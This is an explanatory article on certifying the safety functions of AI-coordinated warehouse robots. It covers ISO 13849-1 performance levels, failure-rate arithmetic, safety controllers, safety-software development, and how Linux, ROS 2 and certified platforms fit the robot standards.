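# Safety certification of robot control systems directed by AI

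## How the control system of a machine is judged safe

Safety certification of a robot control system means showing, against published standards, that the parts of the system that protect people are reliable enough for the danger the robot presents. The practice long predates AI. Its central standard for machinery, ISO 13849-1, first appeared in 1999, and most of the current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023), still derives from stationary factory machines. Companies now use AI to assign tasks, routes or even motions to robots that share a floor with people. Whether such a system, here called an AI coordinator, may help protect those people depends on what the protective parts have to do and how engineers judge them.

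A mobile robot, a self-driving vehicle that moves goods, is carrying a shelf down a warehouse aisle when a worker steps out in front of it. A laser scanner on the robot detects the worker and signals a safety controller, a certified computer that runs only protective functions. The controller commands the drives to stop, and the robot comes to rest before it reaches the worker. Judging the control system safe mostly means judging whether this whole chain will work when it is needed, perhaps after months in which nobody has stepped out.

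Engineers call the job of this chain a safety function. ISO 13849-1, as quoted by IDEC, a maker of industrial safety devices, defines a safety function as a function of the machine whose failure can immediately increase the risk. Most of what a control system does falls outside that definition. For example, a routing program that sends the robot down the wrong aisle wastes time, but the scanner still protects anyone standing there.

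### From hazard to remedy

How reliable a safety function must be depends on what it protects against, so the designer first assesses the machine's risks using the method in ISO 12100, the general standard on risk assessment for machinery. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a guide from the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, describes the procedure. The designer starts by assuming that the machine has no protection, then defines its limits: the space it needs, its lifetime, its intended use, and reasonably foreseeable misuse, including people switching off the safeguards. Next, the designer lists the hazards in every phase of the machine's life, from automatic running to cleaning and fault-clearing, and estimates the risk of each from the severity and probability of the possible harm.

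If a risk is too high, the designer applies remedies in a fixed order. The designer first tries to remove or reduce the hazard by changing the machine itself, which for the warehouse robot could mean a lower top speed or rounded edges. Next come safeguards, such as fences and scanners that trigger a stop. Warnings, instructions and training come last, and Hauke and colleagues accept them as a substitute for technical protection only in exceptional cases, where it is not economically reasonable. The designer must also check that a remedy creates no new hazard and does not make the machine awkward to work with.

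ISO 12100 dates from 2010 and is under revision. According to the Italian standards site Certifico, voting on the latest draft closed on 15 September 2026.

A designer who uses a safety function to reduce a risk needs a target for the function's reliability. ISO 13849-1 grades reliability in five performance levels (PL), from a, the lowest, to e, and offers a decision tree called the risk graph for choosing one. The choice depends on whether the injury would normally heal, whether people are exposed often or for long, and whether a person could get out of the way. Hauke and colleagues apply the graph to a paper-cutting guillotine. The blade can amputate, the operator's hands are under it all day, and it falls too fast to dodge, so the required level is PL e.

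Suppose that a collision with the robot could cause lasting injury, that people seldom cross its path, and that someone in the path would have little chance of getting clear. The graph then gives PL d. If workers cross more often than once every 15 minutes, the required level rises to PL e. If the robot also moves slowly enough for them to step aside, the level returns to PL d. Competent engineers could disagree about any of these inputs, and ISO concedes that every method of risk estimation gives varying results because the criteria are subjective. Standards for particular machines often avoid this disagreement by fixing the level in advance.

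### Stopping, and staying stopped

A safety function ends in a safe state, the condition that the machine must reach and then hold when something goes wrong. For most machines this is standstill, and IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three ways of getting there:

- Stop category 0 cuts power to the motors at once, and the machine coasts or brakes mechanically to rest.
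- Stop category 1 brakes the motors under control and cuts power after they have stopped.
- Stop category 2 brakes in the same way but leaves the power on, so that the drive can hold its position against outside forces.

Cutting power is an attractive way to stop a machine because a broken cable or a blackout has the same effect as a deliberate stop. However, a raised load may drop when its motor loses power, so Hauke and colleagues call for extra mechanical brakes or valves on vertical axes.

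The stop in the aisle is a protective stop, which a safety device triggers. A person triggers an emergency stop by pressing a button. Designers treat the emergency stop as a supplement for when the safeguards have failed or somebody has defeated them, and it cannot replace the scanner.

### What a performance level measures

Each letter corresponds to a band of PFH values, where PFH is the average number of failures per hour that leave the safety function unable to do its job. The safety integrity level (SIL) is a parallel scale from IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, and IEC 62061, its version for machinery. The table compares the two scales, using the bands that Hauke and colleagues and IDEC both list. The last column converts the upper limit of each band into years of continuous running.

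| PL | PFH (dangerous failures per hour) | Corresponding SIL | One failure at the upper limit every |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | none | 1.1 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 11 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 38 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 114 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 1,142 years |

Machinery does not use SIL 4. A designer may follow either ISO 13849-1 or IEC 62061, and may combine components rated on either scale. Machine builders have mostly preferred ISO 13849-1. In a survey that the two standards bodies ran in 2012 and 2013, 90 percent of 715 respondents used it.

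Four properties of the hardware determine the PFH. One is its structure, which ISO 13849-1 sorts into categories B, 1, 2, 3 and 4 (unrelated to the stop categories). Categories B and 1 have a single channel, one path from sensor to motor, so a single fault can disable the safety function. Category 1 differs from B only in using components with a long record in safety work, which generally excludes complex electronics such as microprocessors. Category 2 adds equipment that tests the channel at intervals. In categories 3 and 4 no single fault may disable the function, which in practice nearly always means two channels, either of which can stop the machine. Category 4 must also detect a fault by the next time the function is needed or, if that is not possible, keep working as undetected faults accumulate.

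The next factor is the quality of the parts, expressed as the mean time to dangerous failure of each channel. This is a statistical average across many parts, not a guaranteed figure for any one of them. The simplified calculation counts at most 100 years per channel (2,500 in category 4), so that good components cannot make up for a weak structure. One failure in 100 years is one in 876,000 hours, or 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. That lies in the band for PL c, so a single untested channel can never be rated above PL c.

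Better grades depend on finding faults early. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous faults that the system's own tests detect. Coverage is low from 60 percent, medium from 90 percent and high from 99 percent. In a two-channel system, the danger is that the second channel fails before a test detects that the first has failed. Detection counts only if the machine then reaches its safe state in time.

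The remaining property is resistance to common causes. Heat, dirt or a voltage surge can disable both channels at once, so the second provides no protection. ISO 13849-1 therefore requires a design to score at least 65 points out of 100 on a checklist of countermeasures, such as separate cabling and different technologies in the two channels. Hauke and colleagues explain that the simplified method assumes that, in a design that passes, about 2 percent of a channel's dangerous failures strike both channels. For channels at the 100-year cap, 2 percent of 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ is 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, well within PL e. At 10 percent the result would be 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, which is PL d, and testing for single faults could not raise it to PL e.

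### A worked sum

A real chain consists of several subsystems in series, and its PFH is the sum of theirs. Siemens publishes an example for an emergency stop built around one of its safety controllers, whose figures Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, reprint. It has three parts. Detection, meaning the stop button and the check on its two contacts, contributes 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ dangerous failures per hour. Evaluation, meaning the controller with its input and output modules, contributes 5.00 × 10⁻⁹. Reaction, a pair of heavy-duty switches that cut power to the motor, contributes 1.45 × 10⁻⁹:

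0.906 × 10⁻⁹ + 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ + 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour

The total corresponds to one dangerous failure in about 136 million hours, or roughly 15,500 years. It is below 10⁻⁸, the lower limit of the PL e band, but no higher grade exists, so the function counts as PL e. The controller and its modules account for about two thirds of the total.

The simplified method assumes that the equipment will be in service for 20 years, not 15,500, and that its failure rate will stay constant during that time. Over those 20 years, the chance that this stop function fails dangerously is about 0.13 percent.

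The figure is also less exact than its decimals suggest, and a PFH is best read as an order of magnitude. Under IEC 62061, the same hardware has a PFH of 1.24 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, about 70 percent higher, mainly because that calculation gives the switches a much worse value. The hardware gets the top grade either way. ISO's *Safety of machinery*, Part 3, a 2026 addition to the ISO 13849 series that offers further formulas for PFH, notes that estimation methods can give different results.

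### What a fleet changes

These rates are small for one machine but add up across a fleet. A large warehouse operator may run a thousand robots. If each works 6,000 hours a year, the fleet runs for 6 million hours, and at the PL d limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour, protective stops could fail up to six times a year. A stop as reliable as the Siemens example would fail about once in 23 years across the same fleet. Both figures cover only one safety function per robot, and most robots have several.

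The six dangerous failures would not necessarily cause injuries, because a dangerous failure means only that the protective stop would not work if someone needed it. The robot may finish its shift with nobody in its path, and its ordinary navigation software, which has no safety rating, will usually still steer around people or stop for them. For an injury to follow, someone has to step into the path before a self-test or a missed stop reveals the fault, the navigation software has to fail as well, and the person has to be unable to get clear. PFH does not measure how often this happens. Estimating the number of injuries from it would require data on how people move around the particular warehouse.

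### Faults that have no failure rate

PFH also leaves out systematic faults. It covers only random hardware failures, such as a relay contact welding shut or a transistor burning out. Nobody can predict when a given part will fail, but experience with many such parts gives a failure rate. Systematic faults come from mistakes in the specification, design, manufacture, installation or manual, and they remain until somebody changes whatever contains the mistake.

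Every software bug is a systematic fault, since code does not wear out. Hauke and colleagues cite an estimate of about 25 errors per 1,000 lines in ordinary simple software and two or three in well-written software. Most bugs have no effect until an unusual combination of inputs triggers them.

Redundancy, the main defence against random failures, does little against faults in the program, because two channels that run the same program on the same inputs will produce the same error at the same time. The fleet calculation doesn't apply to these faults either. Six random failures a year would affect different robots on different days, but a faulty software update reaches all 1,000 robots at once.

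To limit software bugs, ISO 13849-1 requires a disciplined development process, which is stricter at higher performance levels. Programmers work from a written specification that someone else has reviewed. They write readable code in a restricted style and test each module, then the assembled program, and finally the finished function against the specification. For PL d and e, they should also trace how data and control pass through the code. After any change, the team repeats the process from the stage that the change affects. The standard relaxes some of these requirements when separate teams have written the two channels' software from different designs, because the same bug is then unlikely to occur in both.

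A performance level combines a number with evidence about how people built the system, and neither can replace the other. A chain of subsystems can have a performance level no higher than that of its lowest-rated member, however small the summed probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFH). Hauke and colleagues explain that the lowest level also reflects software quality and other factors that can't be added up numerically.

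### Standards, roles and certificates

The standards form a hierarchy. Type A standards, including ISO 12100, set out principles for all machinery. Type B standards, such as ISO 13849-1, cover one aspect of safety or one kind of safeguard across many machines. Type C standards set detailed requirements for a particular kind of machine. The type C standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, and the one for mobile robots is ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless industrial trucks. If a type C standard conflicts with a more general one, the type C standard prevails for machines built to it. This hierarchy matters for warehouses because ISO 13849-1 leaves it to type C standards to specify which safety functions a machine needs and at what levels, and to address the special needs of mobile machines, which its drafters did not consider.

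Responsibility passes along a similar chain. The manufacturer designs the robot and documents its safety functions. The integrator combines robots with racks, conveyors, doors and software into a working installation and is responsible for its safety. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, point out that ISO 10218 follows this division. Part 1 addresses robot manufacturers and treats the robot as "partly completed machinery", and Part 2 covers integration. The user, normally the employer, runs the installation, trains the staff, replaces parts before they wear out and carries out any tests the equipment does not run itself. Hauke and colleagues prefer automatic tests because, they warn, people often skip manual ones through laziness, pressure of work or poor information.

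A certified component, such as a scanner or a safety controller, has a PFH and a PL or SIL that hold under conditions its maker sets. Those ratings do not carry over to whatever the buyer builds with it. PLCnext's *Additional application examples*, part of the manual for an industrial controller, describes a ready-made software block for emergency stops. It gives no PL or SIL for the block, on the ground that the classification always depends on the application. Siemens similarly states that users of its worked examples remain responsible for safe operation and must check each example and adapt it to their system.

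Certifying a machine goes further than certifying a component, because the complete robot, with all its safety functions, must meet the standard for its type within stated limits of use. The manufacturer's own staff or an independent test house may do the assessment, unless the law requires an outside body. An installation assessment covers a particular set of machines in a particular building. The integrator has to consider what no component maker could have known, such as where people walk, what blocks a scanner's view and what happens when two robots meet in an aisle. If a rack hides a worker until the robot is closer than its stopping distance, the robot will hit the worker even though every component works as certified.

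## What a certified control stack contains and how it differs from general-purpose software

When a worker steps in front of a warehouse robot, the stop signal passes from a sensor through the safety controller and a network to the motor drives. Designers build these devices so that a detected fault also stops the robot. *Sécurité fonctionnelle en robotique industrielle avec ROS 2* (Bednarczyk and Doisy, 2026) shows a typical layout for a mobile robot. Laser scanners and emergency stop buttons feed the safety controller, and each motor has a brake and two speed sensors. An ordinary industrial computer plans the robot's movements. It shares the network and receives distance measurements from the same scanners, but it cannot prevent a stop.

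### Sensors

A safety laser scanner sweeps a beam around the robot and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. The scanner stores the outline of a protective field and switches off two output signals when anything enters that field. A light curtain does the same when something interrupts a row of beams between two posts, so it suits a fixed opening such as the gate of a robot cell. Both devices keep their outputs on while the area is clear, so a cut cable has the same effect as a detected person. Both also test themselves, and a dirty scanner window or an internal fault turns the outputs off.

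A scanner can pass its self-tests and still miss an obstacle that its beam never reaches. Scanners on mobile robots usually scan one horizontal plane near the floor, so they can miss a table top or a forklift's raised forks. ADAR One, an ultrasonic sensor from the Norwegian company Sonair, has a 180-by-180-degree field of view and detects obstacles at various heights, according to Wiley Industry News' *Adar One 3D Ultrasonic Sensor Expands Safety Concepts in Robotics* (2026). The certification company exida rated it SIL 2 and PL d in June 2026.

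The *EC Type-Examination Certificate* from exida (2026) gives the figures behind that rating. The sensor develops dangerous faults at a rate of 2,951 per billion hours, or about one every 38 years. Its own tests detect 2,801 of these, or 95 percent. The remaining 150 go undetected and make up the PFH of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is one undetected dangerous failure in about 760 years of continuous operation. This uses up 15 percent of what PL d allows for the whole chain, so the controller, network and drives have to share the rest.

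The ADAR One sensor reaches PL d with a single tested channel (Category 2). Pepperl+Fuchs offers ultrasonic and radar sensors that reach PL c when used singly and PL d only with two channels, using a fail-safe controller in both cases. The ADAR One certificate covers one hardware version and software version 2.0.0, and the safety manual is a mandatory part of the certificate. An integrator who installs different software or ignores the manual can no longer rely on the certificate.

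### The safety controller

A safety controller reads its inputs, runs its program and sets its outputs in a short, repeating cycle. In a common design, two processors run the program and compare their results, while other designs run it twice on one processor in different encodings. If the results differ, the controller switches its outputs off. It also tests its memory in the background, and a separate timer, called a watchdog, switches the outputs off if the program fails to finish a cycle on time. The robot then stays where it is until somebody deals with the fault and acknowledges it.

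### A network that nobody has to trust

Separate safety wiring to every drive would be heavy and expensive, so many robots send safety messages over the same network as their ordinary data. Bednarczyk and Doisy describe one protocol for this, Fail Safe over EtherCAT (FSoE). Its designers treat the network as a "black channel", meaning they assume nothing about its reliability and put all the protection into the devices at either end.

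Each message contains a checksum to detect corrupted data and a sequence number to detect missing, repeated or out-of-order messages. Each device has its own address, and a drive acts only on messages sent to that address. If a delay or broken connection keeps a valid message from arriving in time, the receiver's watchdog makes the drive stop its motor. The ordinary computer can forward safety messages without interpreting them. These measures let the connection support safety functions up to SIL 3, even though neither the cable nor the computer that manages the traffic is certified.

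A poor connection therefore causes needless stops more often than it causes danger. But the robot keeps moving until the watchdog reacts. In Bednarczyk and Doisy's example, the robot travels at 1.5 metres per second, so each tenth of a second of delay adds 15 centimetres to its stopping distance, and the integrator has to enlarge the protective field to match.

These measures protect against accidents but not against an attacker who knows the message format and can calculate a valid checksum. According to Genorma's *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, the IEC 61508 series covers malicious acts only in its hazard and risk analysis and refers designers to separate security standards for the rest.

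### Drives

A drive feeds current to a motor. Many drives have built-in safety functions, which IEC 61800-5-2 defines. Safe torque off (STO) carries out stop category 0, which cuts the motor's torque immediately. Safe stop 1 (SS1) carries out category 1, which brakes the motor before cutting torque. Safe stop 2 (SS2) carries out category 2, which stops the motor but keeps it powered while the drive monitors that it stays still. Safely limited speed (SLS) lets the motor run but triggers a stop if its speed exceeds a set limit.

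Bednarczyk and Doisy would use Safe Stop 1 (SS1) when someone enters the approach zone, Safe Torque Off (STO) when a collision is imminent, and Safely-Limited Speed (SLS) wherever people and robots share the floor.

STO takes effect inside the drive and does not depend on the robot's ordinary software. It also backs up SS1. In one common version of SS1, STO follows after a set time whether or not the braking has worked. SS2 and SLS need a trustworthy speed measurement, so the robot has two speed sensors per motor, and the drive stops if their readings don't match. On such machines, electric power usually holds the brakes open and springs close them, so they engage when the power fails.

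### How safety software is made

Because self-tests do not find bugs, assessors judge software largely by how it was developed. Makers of sensors, controllers and operating systems mostly follow IEC 61508-3. The current edition (IEC, 2010) grades its requirements by systematic capability (SC), a rating from 1 to 4 for how well a development process guards against design mistakes. exida rated the ADAR One sensor SC 2, which limits it to safety functions up to SIL 2.

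Development begins with written safety requirements. For the warehouse robot, one might require the controller to command SS1 within 40 milliseconds of a scanner switching off either output. Developers then link each requirement to the design, code and tests, and link each test and piece of code back to a requirement. According to LDRA, which sells software-testing tools, this two-way tracing shows whether the team has met every requirement and whether the program contains code that no requirement calls for.

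Programmers also avoid many convenient features of modern languages. LDRA lists some that IEC 61508-3 advises against because they make checking difficult, including recursion (a routine that calls itself), variables created while the program runs, and loops with several exits. The first two make it hard to predict how much memory the program will need.

On most safety controllers, engineers avoid these problems by connecting ready-made function blocks in a diagram instead of writing code. Nuclear plants use the same method. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes how a library of fully qualified blocks frees control engineers from low-level programming and rules out a range of errors.

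From SIL 2 upwards, IEC 61508-3 highly recommends tests that run every statement in the code, and from SIL 3 it also highly recommends tests that take every branch, according to a summary by Parasoft, another tool vendor. A team that omits a highly recommended technique has to justify leaving it out. SIL 4, which machinery does not use, adds modified condition/decision coverage, which NASA describes as testing every individual condition within a decision.

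Suppose a robot must stop if its front field is occupied, its rear field is occupied or a scanner reports a fault. Two tests, one with everything clear and one with a person in front, take both branches, but they would not reveal that a programmer had connected the rear field to the wrong input. Modified condition/decision coverage requires a test in which the rear field alone causes the stop, which would reveal the error.

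Developers need separate evidence that commands arrive on time, since a correct command that arrives late may not prevent an injury. LDRA concedes that no general method can calculate an upper limit on a program's running time, and that several processor cores sharing memory make the limit even harder to determine. Developers measure the delays under load and leave a margin, and the watchdog stops the machine if a delay exceeds that margin.

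Tools can introduce faults too. A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, can turn a correct program into a faulty one, and a defective test tool can fail to detect an error. IEC 61508 classifies tools from T1 to T3 by the harm they could do, with test tools in T2 and compilers in T3. Demaitre (2026), in *Fennec Engineering earns T2 qualification for Advanced Safety Acceleration Platform*, reports that TÜV Rheinland, a German testing and certification company, took a year to qualify a tool for robot safety software.

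AI programming tools fit badly into this scheme. At a London workshop in June 2026, the ELISA Project, a Linux Foundation group that studies how to use Linux in safety-critical systems, discussed where such tools might help. One speaker argued that AI can improve requirements and generate tests, but that tool qualification depends on determinism, which AI does not offer. The working assumption was that developers may use AI if a person checks its output, but should not yet count that output as safety evidence.

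After the programmers have finished, the integrator still has to set parameters such as the size of the protective field and the maximum speed. A wrong value is as dangerous as a bug. Configuration software usually protects these settings with a password and calculates a checksum over them. The integrator records the checksum at acceptance so that an inspector can later see whether anyone has changed the settings. IEC recently expanded the parameter requirements in IEC 62061, and Hartmann and colleagues note that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 also covers validating the parameters of safety functions.

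An assessor who did not write the software examines all this evidence. The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, publishes a checklist for this assessment. One of its first items is a software development plan suited to the required SIL. Later changes to the code require an analysis of what they could affect. The team then re-verifies the changed module, every affected module, or the whole system.

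The third edition of IEC 61508-3 is expected in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. Voting on it closed on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma. The new edition adds requirements for development tools and for repeating earlier tests after a change. A 2025 draft, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, covered AI only by referring to outside guidance.

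### The software on which AI runs

An AI coordinator usually runs on very different software and hardware. Linux manages the computer, and ROS 2, a widely used collection of open-source robot software, passes data between sensors, planning programs and motors. Developers write much of the AI code in Python and run the models on graphics processors, on site or in a cloud data centre. These tools suit AI because they are fast on average, adaptable and easy to update. The table compares them with certified safety software.

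| | Certified safety software | Linux, ROS 2, Python, graphics processors and cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Runs in a fixed cycle, and a late result triggers a stop | Usually fast, but other programs, memory clean-up in Python, queues on the graphics processor or the internet connection can delay a result |
| Isolation | Runs on separate hardware, or in a partition that the maker has shown to be independent | Programs share processors, memory and drivers, and cloud customers may share machines |
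| Updates | Rare, each with an impact analysis and new tests | Frequent, and a cloud provider may change a service without consulting the user |
| Evidence of correctness | Requirements, design, code and tests linked to one another and independently assessed | Public code review, large test collections and wide use |
| Behaviour on failure | Detected faults lead to the safe state | The program may crash, freeze, restart or continue with a wrong result |
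| Liability | The supplier vouches for stated properties under stated conditions, and the machine's manufacturer answers for the machine | Open-source licences generally exclude warranties and cloud contracts usually limit liability, so the manufacturer has fewer assurances to rely on |

Isolation is especially hard to achieve in Linux. The kernel, the core of the operating system, has about 30 million lines of code, roughly 25 million of which are drivers for particular hardware. It is monolithic, so its parts share one memory space. A speaker from the chipmaker NVIDIA pointed out at the ELISA workshop that any thread can in principle access any memory. A fault in a camera driver could therefore corrupt data that a stop depends on.

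Timing separates certified software from general-purpose software less sharply than it once did. Real-time versions of Linux respond within tight limits almost all the time, and another speaker at the workshop described a test farm that monitors them on real boards over long periods. In the speaker's view, modern processors are so complex that analysis alone can't establish how long a task will take. Certified software that runs on these processors has the same problem, but certified designs add a safe response for when the estimate is wrong.

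Frequent updates to general-purpose software correct security flaws quickly, but a patch to software in a safety function needs an impact analysis and new tests before it is installed. Until then, the integrator has to choose between running software with a known weakness and running software that nobody has reassessed.

Bednarczyk and Doisy conclude that ROS 2 may request a stop, observe the state of the safety functions and adapt the robot's behaviour to them, but may never implement a safety function itself. For example, it can slow the robot near a busy crossing so that the scanner rarely has to intervene. If ROS 2 were responsible for the stop, a software fault could prevent it, and nobody can quantify how often that would happen.

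### Why passing every test is not enough

A program can pass every test its developers wrote and still be impossible to certify. Tests compare the program's behaviour with somebody's expectations, and without written requirements an assessor cannot tell whether those expectations include everything the machine needs to do. A mathematical proof leaves the same gap. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of one tool for proving properties of software, acknowledges that auditors work from structured safety cases and have little use for raw verification results. A safety case is an argument that connects each piece of evidence to a claim about the system.

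Conditions may also change after a program is tested. Even a correct program can fail if another program on the same computer overwrites its memory or occupies the processor when it needs to run. Certification requires evidence that this cannot happen, or that the system will detect it and stop.

Testing also cannot easily demonstrate the low failure rates that safety functions need. A company would need about three million hours without a dangerous failure to show with 95 percent confidence that a stop function meets the PL d limit of less than one such failure per million hours. The fleet of 1,000 robots would need six months to accumulate those hours. Any change to the software would restart the count, and hours in which nobody stepped into a robot's path would provide little evidence of whether it would have stopped.

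IEC 61508-3 allows for existing software that was not developed under its process. A company may argue from a record of past use, or assess the software afterwards and supply the missing evidence. Participants in the ELISA workshop concluded that the first argument, called "proven in use", is not a real safety claim for Linux, even though Linux has run on billions of devices. A record of use counts only if the versions, hardware and working conditions were comparable and somebody noticed and recorded the failures. Linux changes constantly, and most of its users have no reason to report a fault that would matter only in a safety function.

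### Certified operating systems and Linux

Several companies sell products that narrow the gap between the two kinds of software. Most are certified as a "safety element out of context", which means an assessor has judged the component against assumptions about its future use. The buyer has to check that those assumptions hold in the machine. Many certificates also refer to ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, which grades integrity from ASIL A to ASIL D, the highest. Because an ASIL is not a PL, a robot maker has to show separately that the evidence satisfies the machinery standards.

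The operating system QNX OS for Safety has the broadest approval. TÜV Rheinland has certified it to SIL 3 under IEC 61508 and to ASIL D, according to QNX. Autosphere's *QNX Launches QNX OS for Safety (QOS) 8.0 to Accelerate Development* (2025) reports that QNX released version 8.0 in August 2025 as an element out of context. A QNX table of approvals lists the system only as "certifiable" for the machinery standards ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061, meaning a customer could use it in a product that meets those standards.

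Linux has been certified to a lower level, mainly for cars. In May 2025, Red Hat announced that exida had certified its In-Vehicle Operating System to ASIL B as an element out of context. The certification covers only named hardware, starting with one Renesas chip, and customers receive a document listing the conditions of use. Because the certification applies to a particular version of Linux for vehicles, a robot maker cannot rely on it when using an ordinary Linux distribution.

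Elektrobit, an automotive software company, and its partner emlix instead leave most of Linux uncertified and add a separate monitor that supervises the kernel. emlix's *Linux for Safety Applications* reports a positive assessment by TÜV Nord, a German certifier, in March 2024, and describes the approach as applicable to SIL 2 and ASIL B. A footnote in Elektrobit's *EB corbos Linux for automotive* specifies that TÜV Nord issued a positive report on technical feasibility, which falls short of a certificate. The monitor runs on a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines. Automotive World reports that TÜV SÜD, a different German certifier, has certified the base of that hypervisor to ASIL B.

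Other work is at an earlier stage. Canonical, which makes Ubuntu Linux, told the ELISA workshop that it was working with TÜV SÜD towards a safety certificate for its development process. Since 2024, ELISA's volunteers have been writing requirements for kernel code that already exists. They had difficulty getting requirements accepted into the kernel's own files, so they decided to keep them in a separate collection with links to the code. NVIDIA presented a way to protect safety-related data inside the kernel by assigning privilege levels to threads and functions, with a hardware watchdog as the last resort.

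### Certified robot middleware

ROS 2 is middleware, software that sits between the operating system and the application. It has no safety certificate, but Robotics and Automation News (2021) reported that TÜV Nord had certified Apex.OS, a product Apex.AI derived from ROS 2, to ASIL D. The certified version differs considerably from standard ROS 2. Becker (2021), Apex.AI's chief executive, listed real-time execution, complete documentation and many more tests among the additions, and showed the certified version running on QNX instead of Linux.

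Apex.AI now sells the product as Apex.Grace and describes it on the Open Source Robotics Alliance's site as a fork of ROS 2, a separate version that its own developers maintain. The certificate does not cover the thousands of ordinary ROS 2 packages that a developer might add, or the developer's own program. Electronic Design's *Using the Robot Operating System for Automotive Applications* explains that when a product needs certification, its operating system, middleware and application all need it.

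### NVIDIA's safety platform for robots

In June 2026 NVIDIA launched Halos for Robotics, which combines AI computing and safety hardware in one module, the IGX Thor. The module's main processors and graphics processor run the AI. A "safety island" on the same chip has its own processors, memory, power supply and clocks, and can monitor the rest of the chip. In one of the two available configurations, a hypervisor also divides the main processors between Linux, for AI and other applications, and QNX, for safety functions.

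NVIDIA's web page *Robotics Safety* calls Halos OS, the platform's software, "safety-certified". An NVIDIA product brief describes the development processes for the chip and core software as compliant with ISO 26262 up to ASIL D, but only as "compatible up to" SIL 3 under IEC 61508. For random hardware failures, the chip meets ASIL B and is compatible up to SIL 2, or SIL 3 for the safety island. Compatibility is NVIDIA's description of what a customer could achieve, not a certificate for use in robots.

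The existing certificate comes from the car industry. NVIDIA describes Halos Core, the base of the software, as certified to automotive safety standards. For robots, Robotics 24/7's *Automate 2026* (2026) reported in June that TÜV Rheinland was inspecting IGX Thor, Halos OS and the device that connects the sensors. NVIDIA's brief from the same month lists a TÜV Rheinland inspection report among the documents available to customers.

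A robot maker that buys the module can ask NVIDIA's accredited inspection laboratory to check how it integrated the safety elements. The laboratory issues an inspection certificate, which the robot maker takes to an outside body such as TÜV Rheinland or exida for certification of the finished system. This may save considerable work, because the outside body can build on earlier assessments of the platform. The robot maker still has to certify its own safety functions, and NVIDIA states that the platform's robotics middleware is not yet for safety applications.

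## Standards and steps for an AI-coordinated warehouse

A warehouse that combines mobile robots with picking arms comes under several safety standards. Which ones apply depends on the machines and who is responsible for them, not on whether a person, a conventional program or an AI system directs the work.

| Standard | What it covers | Who mainly uses it |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1:2025 | A robot arm before installation | Robot manufacturer |
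| ISO 10218-2:2025 | The arm installed with its gripper, goods, program and other equipment | Integrator |
| ISO 3691-4:2023 | Driverless industrial trucks and the systems that control them | Manufacturer and operator |
| R15.08-1 (American) | A mobile robot as a product | Manufacturer |
| R15.08-2 (American) | Mobile robots in a particular workplace, and fleets | Integrator |
| R15.08-3 (American) | Safe use of mobile robots | Employer |
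| ISO 13855:2024 | Where to place light curtains, scanners and similar safeguards on any machine | Designer and integrator |

### Robot arms and their cells

Part 1 of ISO 10218 covers the arm as it leaves the factory. The 2011 edition required PL d for every robot's safety functions, but the 2025 edition divides robots into two classes, as Hartmann and colleagues describe. An arm is in Class I if it weighs at most 10 kg, exerts at most 50 newtons (about the weight of 5 kg) and moves no faster than 250 millimetres per second. Its safety functions need only PL b. An arm that exceeds any of these limits is in Class II and needs PL d. At 250 millimetres per second an arm takes four seconds to move one metre, so a picking arm that must keep up with orders will normally be in Class II.

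The manufacturer must also give the integrator the PL or SIL, PFH, diagnostic coverage and response time of each safety function. The integrator needs the response time, for example, to work out how far from the arm to put a light curtain.

Part 2 of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) calls the finished installation a robot application, which includes the machinery, the goods and the task program. The standard avoids the term "collaborative robot" on the grounds that only an application can be collaborative. For example, an arm that is harmless with an empty rubber gripper can cut someone when it is holding sheet metal.

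An annex to Part 2 gives a default level for each safety function. *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article from the machine-safety company IBF Solutions, lists PL d for the protective stop and for reduced speed, which may not exceed 250 millimetres per second. The emergency stop needs only PL c, which fits its role as a backup. A designer may depart from a default level after a more comprehensive risk assessment. The article describes the annex as informative, but the standard's table of contents marks it as normative, so anyone who claims to follow the standard must apply it.

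Part 2 describes three ways for people to work near a moving arm:

- In hand-guided control, a person leads the arm with a control device.
- In speed and separation monitoring, the arm slows down or stops as a person approaches, so that it is at rest before they can touch it.
- In power and force limiting, the arm may touch a person, but only with a force and pressure below set limits.

The contact limits cover 29 regions of the body. They distinguish transient contact, in which the arm pushes a body part that is free to move away, from quasi-static contact, in which it clamps the body part against something. Pressure limits matter most for sharp edges and force limits for broad, padded surfaces. The limits are in an informative annex, but the main text requires the integrator to measure the forces and pressures of possible contacts. Contact with the head or face needs its own assessment.

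Both parts now require a cybersecurity threat assessment. If an attack could lead to injury, the manufacturer and the integrator have to take measures such as user authentication or encryption. The assessment should cover an AI coordinator that sends commands to an arm over a network, because an intruder who takes over the coordinator could move the arm.

The American national standard for industrial robots, R15.06-2025, adopts the text of both parts of ISO 10218 and adds a third part on the duties of users, which ISO does not cover (The Robot Report, *A3 releases full three-part national safety standard for industrial robots*, 2026). The Association for Advancing Automation (A3), an industry body, publishes all three parts in one 403-page volume.

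### Mobile robots

ISO 3691-4, *Industrial trucks — Safety requirements and verification* (2023), applies to mobile robots whatever their makers call them, and gives "autonomous mobile robot", "automated guided vehicle" and "bots" as examples. It excludes vehicles on rails, remotely controlled trucks, areas open to the public and severe conditions such as freezers. Its requirements include braking, overspeed detection, stability, and the detection of people in the vehicle's path.

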